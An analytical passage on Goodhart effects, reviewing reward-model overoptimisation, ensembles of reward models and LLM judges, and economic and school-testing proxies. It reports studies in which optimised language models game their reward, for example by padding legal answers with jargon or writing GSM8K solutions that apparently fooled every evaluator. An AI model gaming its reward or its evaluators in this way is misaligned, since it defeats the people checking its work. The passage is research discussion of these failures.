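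True quality doesn't always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can improve throughout, get worse from the start, or get worse and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors are largest for the answers that optimisation favours.

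Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal how well a proxy will track value once it is optimised. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that reason in writing before they judge an answer. On validation tests, these models beat ones that judge immediately, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers optimise a language model against them. This supports Manheim and Garrabrant's warning that a proxy's performance under light optimisation is weak evidence of its performance under heavy optimisation.

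Some tasks have known correct answers, so researchers can check a proxy without a gold network. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used legal questions. As reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward, accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had originally answered correctly, and corrected only four of its original mistakes. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell early in training, from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the divergence was still below 0.01.

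Poor measurement is enough to explain this result. The proxy's correlation with correctness stayed near zero during training, so there was little correlation for optimisation to weaken. The goal was also a single attribute, correctness. The case is a good reason to check a proxy before using it, but it can't show which view of human values is right.

### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make independent errors around a shared latent variable, averaging them should remove most of the overoptimisation, as in the earlier calculation where five indicators nearly matched a perfect measure. This prediction follows from both the few-variables view and the natural abstraction view, and is the most direct test of either so far.

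Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used Gao and colleagues' design with groups of five reward models. All five learned from the same data but started from different random seeds. In some experiments Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree about that much. They tried three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$: the plain average, the lowest score, and

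$$\bar R - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5),$$

which marks an answer down when the models disagree about it.

The groups did clearly better than single models. With best-of-$n$ sampling, their final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The plain average still overoptimised when the labels were noisy, but the two more cautious rules didn't, even when choosing from 12,500 answers. Under reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced its performance.

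These results partly support the idea of independent errors. The cautious rules work by avoiding bad answers that at least one model scores low, so the models can't all have had the same flaws. But all five were trained on the same reversed labels, and averaging can't remove an error that every model shares. This may be why the plain average failed. The gold standard was again a network, so the experiment couldn't detect errors that the gold model shared with the proxies.

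Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and found a smaller benefit. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, reward models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings also diverged further as reinforcement learning went on, as one would expect if an optimiser were exploiting errors specific to one proxy.

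Eisenstein and colleagues tested reward models on summarising Reddit posts, using a still larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the judge. Answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. When the researchers used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge instead, they saw more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning. Apparently, a judge trained on the same data as the proxies can miss some of their errors.

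Averaging reward models didn't prevent the errors they all shared. On a helpful-assistant task, about half of the optimised answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected. The raters hadn't favoured lists, so noise in their choices is an unlikely cause. The reward models had probably extrapolated in the same wrong direction from similar training. Optimised summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and optimisation exaggerated both preferences. This looks more like a proxy that gives length too much weight in a tradeoff.

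Eisenstein and colleagues also trained models to write news summaries that were factually consistent with their sources. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The main explanation is that the reward models didn't measure how informative a summary was, rather than that they measured consistency poorly, since they judged it with about 88% accuracy. This result fits the pluralist prediction best, because optimisation reduced an attribute that the proxy left out. Averaging the reward models couldn't restore that attribute, since none of them measured it. But the researchers chose to reward only one quality, so the result doesn't show how many others people care about.

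*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces this kind of failure if the models are independent draws around the perfect reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that when all the judges share an error, disagreement between them does not reveal it.

Recent language models used as judges share many errors. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

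$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

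Using more varied judges doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Judges from the same family had more similar errors than judges from different families in one dataset, but less similar errors in another. Nobody was trying to fool these judges, so the shared errors were there before any optimisation.

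*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to satisfy several evaluators at once and checked it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that fooled all the evaluators.

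Poor measurement could explain this collapse only if the evaluators share the same errors. That is compatible with the natural abstraction view, since these evaluators presumably learned from similar text. They may share a sense of what looks correct rather than what is correct. If so, their agreement reflects a real latent variable, but the wrong one to optimise.

### Reward models scored on six qualities

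A single accuracy figure may not show which qualities a reward model responds to. Huo, Wang and colleagues (*Probing Preference Representations*, 2025) tested reward models on harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they left the reward model unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict an answer's label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from the reward model's embedding of the answer.

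No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. In the easier version of the test, UltraRM-13B scored 74.5% on helpfulness but only 54.5% on harmlessness, while GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 71.1% and 90.9%. But the benchmark has weaknesses. Five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if their classifiers gave every answer the most common label. The test also shows only that the embedding contains information about a quality, and the reward model may not use that information when it calculates a score.

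Huo and colleagues then trained ten reward models, varying the amount of data and the size of the base model, and optimised the same language model against each. On every quality, the reward model's benchmark score correlated at more than 0.8 with how often the optimised model beat the original. For example, reward models that were better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones tended to produce safer language models.

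A pluralist would expect this, because a proxy can improve only the qualities it responds to. But a general factor could produce the same correlations. More training data probably makes a reward model better at everything, so its harmlessness score would predict helpfulness too. Separating these explanations would require checking whether each score predicts its own quality better than it predicts the other five. The low scores could also come from training data that neglected some qualities, which would be a measurement problem rather than evidence about values.

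An experiment by Huo and colleagues fits the idea that reward models fail on unfamiliar answers. During reinforcement learning, they ignored the reward for any answer whose embedding was far from all the typical examples of the six qualities. In one run, the resulting model beat the original model 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. The gain came from using the proxy only where it was likely to be reliable, without adding attributes to it.

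### National income and a Kentucky school test

Economists have long used national income per person as a proxy for how well people live. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) compares it with a broader measure that combines consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. For each country, this measure is the fraction of American consumption at which life as a random American would be as good as life as a random person in that country.

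Income per person and welfare correlate at 0.98, yet across 13 countries with detailed household data, the median gap between them is about 35%. France had 67% of American income per person but 92% of American welfare, because French people lived longer, had more leisure and were less unequal. The correlation is high despite such gaps because the richest countries have dozens of times the income of the poorest. An error of a third barely affects a comparison between France and Malawi, but it can change whether France ranks above or below another rich country.

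This is good evidence for low statistical dimension, since one number captures most of the differences between countries. It also partly supports pluralism, because much of the remaining variation comes from attributes that income leaves out. For example, longer lives and more leisure raise French welfare above French income, which random measurement error wouldn't explain, although the size of the gap depends on how Jones and Klenow value an extra year of life. Their welfare measure is also a proxy, and it omits things such as political freedom.

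However, the correlation only shows that income tracks welfare when income isn't being targeted. Jones and Klenow compared existing countries and didn't test what happens when a government raises income by any available means. If France gave up its long holidays to produce more, its income would rise by more than its welfare, which might even fall.

In the early 1990s, Kentucky officials targeted a proxy when they introduced a new school test and tied rewards and penalties for schools to their scores. The state's pupils also took part in a national assessment that carried no such consequences. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) compared the gains on the two tests in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. The table gives these gains in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

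| Subject and period | Gain on Kentucky's test | Gain on the national test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, fourth grade, 1992–1994 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, fourth grade, 1992–1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, eighth grade, 1992–1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

About a quarter of the mathematics gain on Kentucky's test also appeared on the national test, but none of the reading gain did. Chance errors can't explain such large differences, because both tests average the scores of many pupils. Schools had probably learned to prepare pupils for Kentucky's test in particular. Some of the difference could be real learning that the national test missed, since the tests didn't cover exactly the same material, but it is hard to see how the state's fourth-graders could become much better readers in two years without any sign of it on another reading test.

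Coaching could produce this result even if reading were a single latent ability, not many separate skills, and that ability explained every pupil's scores on both tests. It could raise one score without raising the ability, as with the resident whom the city coaches to report better sleep. A pluralist could equally say that the test sampled only some of what good readers can do and that schools neglected the rest. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether pupils got worse at the skills that Kentucky's test left out. The flat national reading score doesn't settle this, because gains in some skills could have offset losses in others.
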